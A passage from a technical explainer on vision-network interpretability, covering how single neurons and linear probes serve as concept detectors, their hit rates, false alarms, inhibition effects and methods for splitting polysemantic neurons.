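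CLIP's Trump neuron has more surprising inhibitors. While sorting images for this neuron, Goh and colleagues noticed that four pictures related to black and gay rights had strongly negative activations before the ReLU. They then took the top ten image search results for "black rights" and the top ten for "gay rights", without looking at the activations first. Most of these images had activations 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

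Nobody has published the neuron's activation for pictures that show Trump together with symbols of gay rights or the civil rights movement. If the effects added up, a rainbow flag that lowered the activation by 5 would hardly matter for a clear portrait with an activation of 35. But it would reduce the activation for a small face in a crowd from 8 to 3, below a detection threshold of 5. The monitor would therefore be least sensitive to pictures that connect Trump with these movements.

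### Neurons that respond to absence

Some neurons become more active when a concept is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give a definition. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged image lowers the neuron's activation:

activation(image with the concept) < activation(same image without it).

Such a neuron needs a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, and either another concept or a constant bias to keep it active when the first concept is missing. One channel in ResNet-50, for example, responds to Border Collies and is inhibited by patterns typical of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This helps the network tell the two breeds apart.

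A monitor that uses this channel to detect Border Collies could miss one standing beside a Leonberger, because Leonbergers lower the channel's activation. For the same reason, the channel would be even worse for detecting Leonbergers. An alarm for low values would not help, because the channel's output after the ReLU is zero both when a Leonberger strongly inhibits it and when the image, such as a picture of a teapot, contains nothing that activates it.

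To test how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 ImageNet images that most strongly activated each channel in a network's last layer and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was random, one of the eight in the image collection that activated the channel least, or one of those that activated it most. The table gives the average activation over all channels and images.

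| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a Vision Transformer. The researchers also tested the concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas exclude with NOT. Patches with these concepts lowered the activation no more than random patches did. "NOT football field" in such a formula therefore means that the neuron's region doesn't overlap with football fields, not that a football field inhibits the neuron.

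The experiment shows that nearly every channel has something that inhibits it, but not that inhibition often causes missed detections. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches from the whole collection for their strong effect, and ordinary photographs may rarely contain anything comparable. They also averaged the activations over the whole map before the ReLU, so a patch could lower the average by making the activations in its own corner strongly negative, without changing the response to the object. A monitor that uses the maximum, or averages after the ReLU, might be affected much less.

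Inhibition affects the network's predictions. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the channel that mattered most and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the image's border. This changed the classification of 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of the difference probably arose because a piece of another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of classifications and random patches changed 3.5%.

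Hesse and colleagues' clearest example of a missed detection comes from skin lesions. They trained a network on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch nearby and no malignant lesion did, an extreme version of a bias in a real dataset. The network then recognised 99% of malignant lesions without a patch and none of those with one. A common correction trains the network not to use the patch as evidence for "benign". After this correction, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. According to Hesse and colleagues, it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". When they corrected for that as well, it recognised 43% of malignant lesions with a patch. The neuron in this example is an output whose label is fixed by training, so even a correctly labelled neuron can miss a concept because of something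 else in the picture.

### One filter compared with many

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, set out to measure how much a network spreads its concepts over several neurons. They used the more than 60,000 annotated images from Network Dissection, which cover 1,189 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. Most of their tests were on AlexNet, whose five convolutional layers are called conv1 to conv5. For each concept, they compared a single filter with a learned combination of all the filters in the layer.

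They used two tasks. Segmentation means marking which pixels show the concept, and it was possible for the 682 concepts with pixel annotations. As in Network Dissection, a filter counted as active at a position if its activation was in the top 0.5% for that filter. The single-filter method used the filter whose active region best overlapped the concept in the training images. The combination gave each filter k a weight wₖ and marked a position when

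σ(sum over filters of wₖ · activeₖ) > ½,

where activeₖ is 1 or 0 and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Classification means deciding whether the concept is anywhere in the image, which is closer to what a monitor does. The multi-filter classifier combined each filter's average activation over the map. To build the single-filter classifier, Fong and Vedaldi kept the filter with the largest weight, positive or negative, and trained a new classifier on it alone. They measured accuracy on sets in which half the images contained the concept.

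The following table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on images not used for training.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These shares include ties and don't show how large the gains were. For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best filter. Fong and Vedaldi also tested VGG16, GoogLeNet and several versions of AlexNet trained without category labels. Combinations improved the results two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in those trained without. They conclude that networks trained without labels spread these concepts more widely.

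Combining about 50 of the 256 filters in conv5 was enough for most kinds of concept in classification, and about 15 were enough for scenes. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the 16-filter version as one of its baselines. These numbers are only a rough guide to how many filters carry a concept, because several filters may carry the same information. For materials and parts, performance fell beyond 8 filters because the extra weights were harder to learn.

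Learning problems also explain most of the cases in which a single filter did better than a combination. In segmentation, the concepts involved mostly had between 10 and 100 training images, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. In classification, 103 of the 133 such concepts in conv5 appeared in at most 20 training images, and all but one of the 133 appeared in fewer than 100. With so few examples, a combination of 256 filters can fit accidental details of the training images. These cases are therefore poor evidence that the network stores the concepts in one filter. An operator with only 20 pictures of a rare concept may still do better with one filter than with a badly trained combination.

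Scores for individual images provide the closest evidence of missed detections. Overlap scores usually add up the areas over all images, so a few large successes can hide many failures. When Fong and Vedaldi scored each image separately, the best filters for "dog" and "train" had no overlap with the object in many images, often because the filter did not exceed its threshold anywhere in the image. For dogs and airplanes, most of the regions marked by the combination of filters were informative even near the bottom of its non-zero scores, whereas those marked by the single best filter made sense only in higher-scoring images.

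Some of these misses come from the strict threshold. AlexNet's conv5 map normally has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so a filter that is active at 0.5% of positions is active at fewer than one position per image on average. A lower threshold would detect some of the missed dogs but add false alarms. Net2Vec shows that combinations of filters carry more information about most concepts than single filters do, but it doesn't report hit rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how many detections an operator would gain.

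### Newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, and the other networks in Net2Vec are also old. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of the effects of removing many of a network's weights, includes a similar comparison on a Vision Transformer. The figures here are for the network before any weights were removed. For each of 100 image classes, the researchers ranked the neurons in a block of the network by how well each distinguished the class from the other 99. They then trained a classifier on the best neuron or the best eight, and tested it on images they had not used for ranking or training.

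The score is the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher value than a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance. In the early blocks, the best single neuron scored 0.782 and the best eight together scored 0.884. Using eight neurons instead of one thus cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 21.8% to 11.6%. In the late blocks, eight neurons reached 0.963. Combining neurons therefore also helps outside AlexNet, although neither this ranking score nor Net2Vec's accuracy is a hit rate.

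CLIP gives a rougher comparison. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier for the ImageNet categories that used only three neurons per category on average, and its top five guesses included the right category for 56.4% of images. Ranking the right category first is harder, yet linear probes in their tests with pasted text did so for 74.2% of the unaltered images. Three neurons carry a surprising amount of information about a category but miss much of what CLIP can recognise.

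Combinations of neurons can also miss examples of a concept. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) examined which examples Net2Vec's combinations captured best. The combinations captured larger objects better, and how well they captured wheels also depended on the wheel's orientation and the type of vehicle. A combination trained on one kind of example may therefore miss others for the same reason that a single neuron does.

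### Why misses are harder to notice

An operator who reviews the images that raised alarms will soon notice false alarms. Misses are among the images that raised no alarm, which nobody normally inspects. Suppose 200 of 100,000 images contain the concept and the monitor raises 1,000 alarms, 120 of them correct. Reviewing the alarms reveals all 880 false ones. The 80 misses are among the other 99,000 images, about one in every 1,240. Someone who checked a random 1,000 of these would have a 45% chance of finding no misses.

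Checking the label against the top-activating images doesn't reveal misses either, because it measures only precision. To measure misses, an operator has to start with images known to contain the concept and count how many fail to activate the neuron. Goh and colleagues did something similar by searching the web for photographs of public figures giving speeches. But they removed photographs that did not clearly show the person's face, which a monitor would be most likely to miss. They acknowledge that images gathered this way may not be representative. A test set for misses needs small, partly hidden and unusual examples, and it has to come from a source other than the images the neuron flagged.

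## Measured hit rates and false alarms of the most selective neurons

An operator needs to know a neuron's hit rate and its share of false alarms at the same threshold, on images where the concept is about as rare as it would be in practice. The charts for CLIP give precision without the hit rate, and Net2Vec's accuracy scores do not separate misses from false alarms. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured both hit rates and false alarms for neurons that seem highly selective by common standards.

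In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and the other on 205 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they showed online workers the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the regions that drove the response. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. Zhou and colleagues accepted a theme if it fitted more than 75% of the images, and about 60% of the neurons in each layer met this standard. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, they found 15 neurons for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, although the network's training labels named only scenes.

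### Six ways to score a neuron

Gale and colleagues worked mainly with the ImageNet version of AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 5,210 neurons in the last three layers before the output: 233 in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Each neuron in fc6 and fc7 takes input from the whole previous layer and produces one number per image, so there is no activation map to summarise.

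The network as a whole classified all these images correctly, including any butterflies that a neuron missed.

Each score compares a neuron's activations for one ImageNet category with its activations for all the others.

1. Precision is the share of the neuron's 60 top-activating images that belong to the category. This approximates the test by Zhou and colleagues, with ImageNet's labels in place of the workers' themes.
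2. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the average activation for the category and μ₂ is the average for all other images.
3. A neuron is localist if every image in the category activates it more than any other image does.
4. Recall at perfect precision is the share of the category's images that activate the neuron more than every image outside the category.
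5. Recall at 95% precision is the hit rate when 5% of the alarms may be false.
6. Maximum informedness is the largest difference between hit rate and false-positive rate at any threshold, for whichever category gives the best result. A perfect detector scores 1.

The first two scores made many neurons look selective. In fc7, 14 of the 2,239 neurons had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. But a neuron with a high CCMAS can still produce many false alarms, because the score compares only averages. A score of 0.9 means that the average activation for the category is 19 times the average for all other images. Suppose a neuron averages 19 for a category with 1,241 images, while 2% of the other images produce an activation of 50 and the rest produce zero. The other images then average 1, so the CCMAS is 0.9, but about 14,400 of them activate the neuron more than a typical image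 in the category does.

The stricter scores were much lower. No neuron was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 8%, for unit fc7.255, which responds to Monarch butterflies. This neuron had a precision of 97% and a CCMAS of 0.90, but at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

Perfect precision is a strict standard because a single mislabeled photograph can greatly lower the score. Recall at 95% precision should be less sensitive to such mistakes, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern with that measure.

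### The Monarch butterfly neuron

Of the 60 images that most activate unit fc6.1199, 59 show Monarch butterflies. This is a precision of 98%, well above the 75% standard. The unit's CCMAS is 0.92 and its maximum informedness is 0.82.

The image set contains 1,241 Monarchs. The table shows how a Monarch alarm on this neuron would perform at three thresholds. The first row comes directly from the paper, and the other two follow from its counts and scores.

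| Threshold | Monarchs detected | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the 60th image | 59 | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Maximum informedness | 1,018 to 1,169 | 82% to 94% | at most 98.7% |
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 | 94.2% | about 99% |

The neuron misses 1,182 of the 1,241 butterflies at the threshold that makes it look like a butterfly detector. Lowering the threshold recovers most of the missed butterflies but also produces a large number of false alarms. The neuron is inactive for 72 butterflies (5.8%), so no threshold above zero would detect them.

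The paper's methods section defines "false alarm rate" as the false-positive rate. But the rates above 99% in its results must be the share of alarms that are false, because a false-positive rate that high would put informedness below 0.01.

Even on that reading, the paper's false-alarm figures are slightly too high, though the difference matters little in practice. The neuron with the highest informedness, another Monarch neuron, scored 0.91, so its false-positive rate is at most about 9%, or about 64,800 of the 720,295 images without a Monarch. If it raised that many false alarms and detected all 1,241 Monarchs, about 98% of its alarms would be false, compared with the paper's "> 99%". The paper also gives "> 99%" for fc6.1199, where at most 98.7% of alarms can be false.

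As in the airplane example, most of the false alarms are due to the low base rate, since only one image in 581 shows a Monarch. Informedness weights the hit rate and the false-positive rate equally however rare the concept is, so the threshold that maximises it can be far too low for an alarm.

Informedness equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, or an informedness of 0.71. By this measure, both Monarch neurons separate their category from the rest better than the airplane unit does, although the networks and images differ. The disagreement over "object detectors" is therefore partly about what to call neurons with these error rates.

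Gale and colleagues suggest that a neuron might reasonably count as a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A threshold that detected 621 Monarch butterflies would need to produce fewer than 621 false alarms, which means a false-positive rate below 0.09%. All three thresholds in the table fail this test, but one between the first two might pass.

### Buses and synthesised images

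To see whether newer networks do better, Gale and colleagues tested three neurons that Network Dissection had ranked as the best match for "bus" in their networks. They used images from ImageNet, which has three bus categories: school bus, trolleybus and minibus.

| Network and training images | Neuron | Average for buses | Average for other images | Precision in top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 4e:494 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0% |
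| GoogLeNet, scenes | 4e:824 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27% |
| VGG-16, scenes | conv5_3:20 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53% |

All three neurons respond more to buses than to other images on average. But none of the images that most activate 4e:494 shows a bus, so raising the threshold of a bus alarm based on that neuron would eventually remove every correct detection. A polysemantic neuron labelled with its weaker concept would behave this way, as the neuron for snow sports and dogs does when its label is "dog". The figures also fit other explanations. Network Dissection chose the label using a different image collection, and its test can accept a label that overlaps only slightly with the neuron's active region.

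Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what a neuron responds to from synthesised images. They made the images by combining feature visualization with an image generator, which keeps them looking natural. For each neuron, five or six people saw a panel of 100 images and judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count. Anyone who answered "yes" also named the object.

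| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" answers | Agreement between people's name and the top image's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the neurons with at least 80% "yes" answers. Few hidden-layer neurons reached that level, and for most that did, the name people gave did not match the photograph that activated the neuron most.

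The output neurons are a useful control because training assigns each of them a category. About 41% of them still failed to reach 80%, so a neuron can have a definite label without producing images that people recognise. The low figures for conv5 and fc6 therefore probably understate how many neurons respond to something definite. The instructions also deliberately excluded texture detectors.

### A good detector with the wrong label

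Despite these results, the neurons may be good detectors of something other than an ImageNet category. Zhou and colleagues examined 256 neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer and found that 115 did not detect objects. They suggest that learning may have been incomplete, or that these neurons may detect textures or parts of objects. Their list of possible themes included textures and object parts, along with colours, surfaces and whole scenes, whereas Gale and colleagues scored neurons only against object categories.

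This choice matters a great deal for general concepts. Suppose a neuron detects dogs perfectly in a set of 1,000 equally common categories, 100 of which are dog breeds. Scored as a detector for one breed, it would have a hit rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 99/999, or 9.9%, and an informedness of 0.90, and 99% of its alarms would be false. These scores are close to those of the best Monarch neuron, but here the false alarms occur only because the label covers one breed instead of all dogs.

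The Monarch neurons cannot be quite like this, because a general butterfly detector would not have 59 Monarchs among its 60 top images unless it responded to them more strongly than to other butterflies. But a detector for part of a wing pattern might have that many. It could respond strongly to Monarchs with open wings, more weakly to similar patterns elsewhere, and not at all to a Monarch whose wings are out of view. Gale and colleagues conclude that fc6.1199 responds to features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories, but they don't know what those features are.

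Ji and colleagues describe a part detector, neuron 39 in ResNet-50. It responds mainly to cat eyes, and silencing it reduces the network's accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. Even if it detects cat eyes very well, a cat alarm based on it would probably miss a cat seen from behind.

Attributing the fault to the label instead of the neuron, as this reply does, does not make the operator's alarm any more accurate. But a better label helps the operator choose another neuron or decide that a wing pattern is worth detecting in itself.

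Zhou and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the top 60 images. They tested neurons on 8,220 scene photographs in which people had marked the objects, and found that many neurons outlined their objects very well. The objects with their own neurons tended to be the most useful for telling scenes apart. The number of neurons an object had correlated at 0.84 with how many kinds of scene it best identified, and at 0.54 with how common the object was. These results are evidence that the network contains object detectors, but they come from the kinds of scene on which it was trained. The test by Gale and colleagues is harder because a neuron has to separate one category from hundreds of thousands of varied photographs.

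### Polysemantic or merely unselective

Low selectivity doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron could raise false alarms because it also responds to an unrelated concept, because it detects a texture that many categories share, or because it responds weakly to many things. The scores by Gale and colleagues would be similar in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to sort the images that caused false alarms by what they show. Two distinct groups, such as butterflies and traffic signs, would suggest a polysemantic neuron, while a shared orange-and-black pattern would suggest a texture detector.

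Misses are even weaker evidence of polysemanticity. A second trigger adds activations, but it doesn't directly explain why the neuron was inactive for 72 butterflies. The network classified all 72 correctly, so other neurons must have carried enough information to recognise them. The six lamp neurons show how misses can occur even without unrelated concepts, since each responds to a different kind of lamp. A monitor on one of them would miss the other kinds even if the neuron responded only to its own kind.

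Gale and colleagues offer a different explanation for the lack of fully selective neurons. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found localist neurons for particular letters and words in small recurrent networks trained to remember words rather than classify images. These neurons appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned them one at a time. Mixed codes for several words can blend into an ambiguous pattern, while separate neurons keep the words distinct. AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so it may benefit less from such neurons. This resembles the toy models in which concepts that rarely occurred together shared neurons. But Gale and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks were also very small, which alone could explain the difference.

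### Why top-activating images hide both errors

The "Monarch butterfly" label is based on the 60 images with the highest activations, which make up 0.008% of the image set. The butterflies that the neuron misses all have lower activations, so none of them can appear in this sample. Most of the false alarms are also outside it. Detecting at least 82% of the butterflies requires a threshold low enough to include many images ranked far below the 60th, and nobody inspected those when choosing the label.

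The checking procedure can also make a label seem more accurate than it is. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same worker chose a theme from the 60 images and then marked which of them fitted it. A worker who does both will naturally choose the theme that covers the most images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different images from those used to choose it.

They also point out that many researchers look only at the top images because most scores other than precision require labeling far more images. Gale and colleagues avoided this work by using ImageNet's existing labels, which limited them to ImageNet's categories.

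### Scores that overlook a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores can detect a faulty label. They took neurons whose best or correct label they knew and damaged the labelling in two ways. In one test, they removed the label from a random half of the images that had it, which makes the concept too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the other, they added the label to random images until twice as many had it, which makes the concept too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

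Eighteen scores were tested on vision and language models. The table shows how often five of them fell noticeably, and renames them in terms of a monitor's hit rate and precision.

| Score | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation with activation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

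Adding labels never lowered precision, just as the label "animal", though too broad, had perfect precision for a neuron that responds only to dogs and cats. The hit rate has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. A neuron that responds to all cats also responds to all black cats, so its hit rate as a "black cat" detector is still 100%.

Polysemantic neurons have the second problem. Oikarinen and colleagues treat "cat" as too narrow a label for a neuron that responds to cats or cars. Precision can reveal this only if the checked images include cars. If the neuron also misses many cats, the label is too broad as well, because it covers cats that don't activate the neuron.

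Balanced accuracy often fails to detect labels that are too narrow, because most concepts are rare. If a neuron fires on every Monarch image and no others in the image set used by Gale and colleagues, removing half of the Monarch labels makes half of its alarms false. These false alarms are only about 620 of more than 720,000 images, so balanced accuracy falls from 100% to 99.96%, less than the 0.1-percentage-point change that Oikarinen and colleagues required. Informedness, the measure behind the airplane unit's 85.6%, has the same weakness.

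Only five scores passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 combines both errors in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For fc6.1199 at the threshold set by its 60th image, this is 118 / (118 + 1 + 1,182), or 0.09. Its precision at that threshold is 0.98.

Mixing top images with random ones doesn't solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested this common shortcut by calculating correlation on 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation then detected added labels for only 60% of neurons, because the sample still contained far too many top images.

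A further comparison tested whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while precision scored 0.67. Most of the neurons were output neurons, whose correct labels are known from training, so this ordering of the scores may not hold for hidden layers.

### Predicting activations from a label

A label that fully described a neuron would let someone predict its activation on a new image. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images not used to choose the labels. A vision-language model estimated how likely each image was to contain the labelled concept, and they compared these estimates with the neuron's activations.

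For neurons in the late layers of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for labels from Network Dissection, 0.09 for labels from MILAN, and 0.19 for labels from CLIP-Dissect. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

An alternative method describes a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This is the reverse of a linear probe, which predicts a concept from neuron activations. With ImageNet's own category names, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose to 0.29. With a larger vocabulary and a vision-language model to identify the concepts in each image, it reached 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in activation.

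They also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network's output. A score of 1 means no disturbance, and 0 means the predictions did no better than always using the neuron's average. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.02 and the best weighted sums scored 0.07.

These results depend partly on the vision-language model, which may fail to recognise a concept or associate its name with the wrong thing. A low correlation doesn't prove that an alarm would fail, because activation may vary with an object's size or position, which a label doesn't describe, while a threshold could still separate the right images from the rest. But the test shows that a single label describes little of a neuron's behaviour on ordinary images.

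Longer descriptions can also show when a low threshold would be fairly safe. Neuron 140 in the same layer responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so lowering the threshold of a "bird" alarm on it would mostly catch more birds. Lowering the threshold of a snow-sports alarm on neuron 136 would add false alarms from dogs.

### Testing labels on generated images

Ji and colleagues check each proposed label more directly, by generating pictures of it. They first keep only neurons with a clear preference, those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. They cut out the regions that activate each neuron in its 20 top images, sort these regions into groups and use CLIP to propose two concepts per group. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more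 than 99% of ordinary images do.

For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. Part of this advantage comes from a verification step that discards every label scoring below the initial average and then averages the rest. If four labels scored 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, their average would be 60%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 85% without improving any label. Without this step, the method averaged 73%.

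The method still produces more useful labels in some cases. Earlier methods labeled one neuron in a Vision Transformer "brush", while Ji and colleagues describe it as responding to "bristles of various colors". Another neuron's label changed from "dog" to "short dense coat". These descriptions support the idea that a neuron that detects an object poorly may be better at detecting a part or texture.

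The activation rate is a hit rate on generated pictures, which may show the concept more clearly than ordinary photographs. The generated pictures may also differ from those a monitor would receive. For a network trained on satellite images, they had the wrong perspective and texture, and the average activation rate fell to 75%.

A neuron's hit rate does not directly measure its false alarms. If its activation exceeded the alarm threshold on 1% of images, it would raise 500 alarms on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If the neuron's label named a category with 50 images and the neuron detected 86% of them, 43 alarms would be correct and 457 false. More of the alarms would be correct if the label named a broader concept, such as "short dense coat", but someone would have to check the 500 images to find out how many.

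## Reading combinations of neurons instead of one

In the pentagon example, neither neuron alone could detect concept 3, but a weighted sum of the two could. The weights were easy to find because the example gave the direction of every concept. In a trained network, someone has to estimate these weights.

### Learning the weights from labelled images

A linear probe takes the list z of a layer's activations for an image and computes v·z + b, where v holds one weight per neuron and b is a constant. It raises an alarm when the result is positive. To train it, someone collects images with and without the concept, and a program adjusts v and b to minimise

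−(average of log σ(v·z + b) over images with the concept) − (average of log(1 − σ(v·z + b)) over the others),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This total is small when images with the concept get high scores and the others get low ones.

A probe can also use neurons as evidence against a concept. Suppose neuron A gives 1 for cats and 1 for cars, while neuron B gives 1 for cars only. Then A − B is 1 for cats and 0 for cars, so a probe that computes A − B avoids the false alarms that cars cause in a monitor on A. But the probe will learn to subtract B only if the training images without cats include some cars. If they all show landscapes, A alone perfectly separates images with cats from those without, and the probe may be no better than the neuron. When cars appear in 1% of images, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none. Subtracting B can also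 cause misses, since both neurons may give 1 for a cat sitting on a car, making the difference 0.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Every probe classified all 100 training images correctly, but this is weak evidence that it could recognize the object, because the layer has far more activations than there were images. On new images, half of which contained the object, the probes averaged 81% accuracy. A probe with that accuracy on both kinds of image would be correct in only about 4% of its alarms if the object appeared in 1% of images.

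The airplane unit in VGG-16 had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 81% for probes. This doesn't show that a neuron is more accurate than a probe, because Bau and colleagues chose that unit for how well it matched airplanes, while the 81% is an average over many objects.

Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies the concept. To test this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a second set of probes without any images of the concept. For horses, they collected 50 false alarms from the first probe on images without horses, then trained a new probe to separate those 50 from other images without horses. Across the 148 objects, the second probes still averaged 74% at detecting the original object. The average cosine between the first and second probes' weights was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

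They conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that accompany the target concept. The comparison may overstate this reliance, because they used the first probe to choose the second probe's training images. Even a probe that responded only to the shape of a horse would produce some false positives, perhaps on donkeys, and a second probe trained on those images could learn much the same shape.

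The images that score highest on the probes are more direct evidence. For the "car" probe, they include roads, vegetation and buildings. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Such a car probe could raise false alarms for empty streets and miss a car in a showroom. When the researchers trained the weights to match the object's outline, the car probe responded more to shiny metal, but this training requires annotators to mark the object in every image. Using the same weights at every position in the activation map also helped and needs no extra annotation.

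A linear probe can recover only information that is linearly readable from the layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes with the accuracy of the models' own answers to distinguish perceptual failures from cognitive ones. If a probe can read an object's orientation from the activations but the model answers wrongly, the information was available and the error arose later in the model. If the probe fails too, monitoring that layer with different linear weights is unlikely to help.

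The CLIP classifier mentioned earlier, with an average of three neurons per category and a top-five accuracy of 56.4%, falls between a single neuron and a full probe. Its main advantage is that a person can read it. OpenAI used a sparse probe to see which concepts CLIP combines for a category. Someone who finds a finance neuron among the few that identify piggy banks can guess that dollar signs will cause errors. This is much harder to guess from a full probe, which has a weight for every neuron. Full probes also make the same kind of mistake. Goh and colleagues pasted the word "trash" onto photographs and fooled probes that had access to the whole layer.

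### Splitting one neuron into its meanings

One can also start with a polysemantic neuron, rather than a concept and labelled examples, and try to separate the things it responds to. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this for a late layer of 2,048 neurons in Inception V3. They took the 100 images that most activated the chosen neuron and described each image by the average activation of each neuron in the layer. A program grouped images with similar descriptions and discarded outliers and groups of fewer than five images. The average description of each remaining group, scaled to length one, is its concept vector. A monitor could use this vector as the weights for a linear detector.

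Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a vector for each. A net-like pattern dominated three of the neuron's top images, but this group was too small for the method to give it a vector. For a neuron that responds to underwater scenes, the result depended on how different two groups had to be for the method to keep them separate. With one setting it found a single concept, and with another it separated scuba divers from other underwater scenes.

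Eight people, three of them specialists, tested concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer. They always spotted an image that belonged to a different concept, and agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images in a group are much closer to their concept vector than to the original neuron's direction, which is expected because the vector is the average of those images' activations. A monitor has to separate these images from all others, and the study doesn't measure how often it would fail. Since the activations are never negative, the vector has no negative weights, so unlike a probe, it can't subtract evidence for cars.

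*PURE*, the method that separated hairy dogs from mazes, groups a neuron's images by contributions from the layer below. The contribution of neuron i to the activation of neuron k is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ.

Here A is an activation, and the derivative shows how much a small change in neuron i would change neuron k. Grouping images by contributions ignores things in the picture that don't affect the neuron. For example, one neuron in the study responds to vegetation on the horizon. Grouping by activations can separate two of its images because one contains a boat and the other an airplane, even though neither object drives this neuron.

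In ResNet-101, *PURE* produced more coherent groups of cropped images than grouping by activations did, as measured with CLIP. Its groups were almost as coherent as those made with DINOv2. No people rated the groups, and the main comparison always split a neuron's images into two groups, whether or not the neuron had two meanings.

An operator could use this method to filter alarms from unit 4e:55. When the neuron exceeded its threshold, a program would calculate the contributions and keep the alarm only if they were closer to the cat group than to the car group. Calculating the contributions requires an extra backward pass through part of the network. The filter could remove false alarms caused by cars, but it would still miss any cat that failed to activate the neuron.

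Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, go further and replace the neuron with several new ones, called subunits. They group the neuron's strongest activations by the contributions from the layer below, using a program that sets the number of groups automatically. They then divide the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. If one group relies on an input much more than the others do, its subunit gets the whole weight. If no group or set of groups clearly dominates, all the subunits share the weight equally.

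For example, suppose a neuron has four inputs with the weights shown below, and each input is 1 when its pattern is present.

| Input | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Windscreen | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
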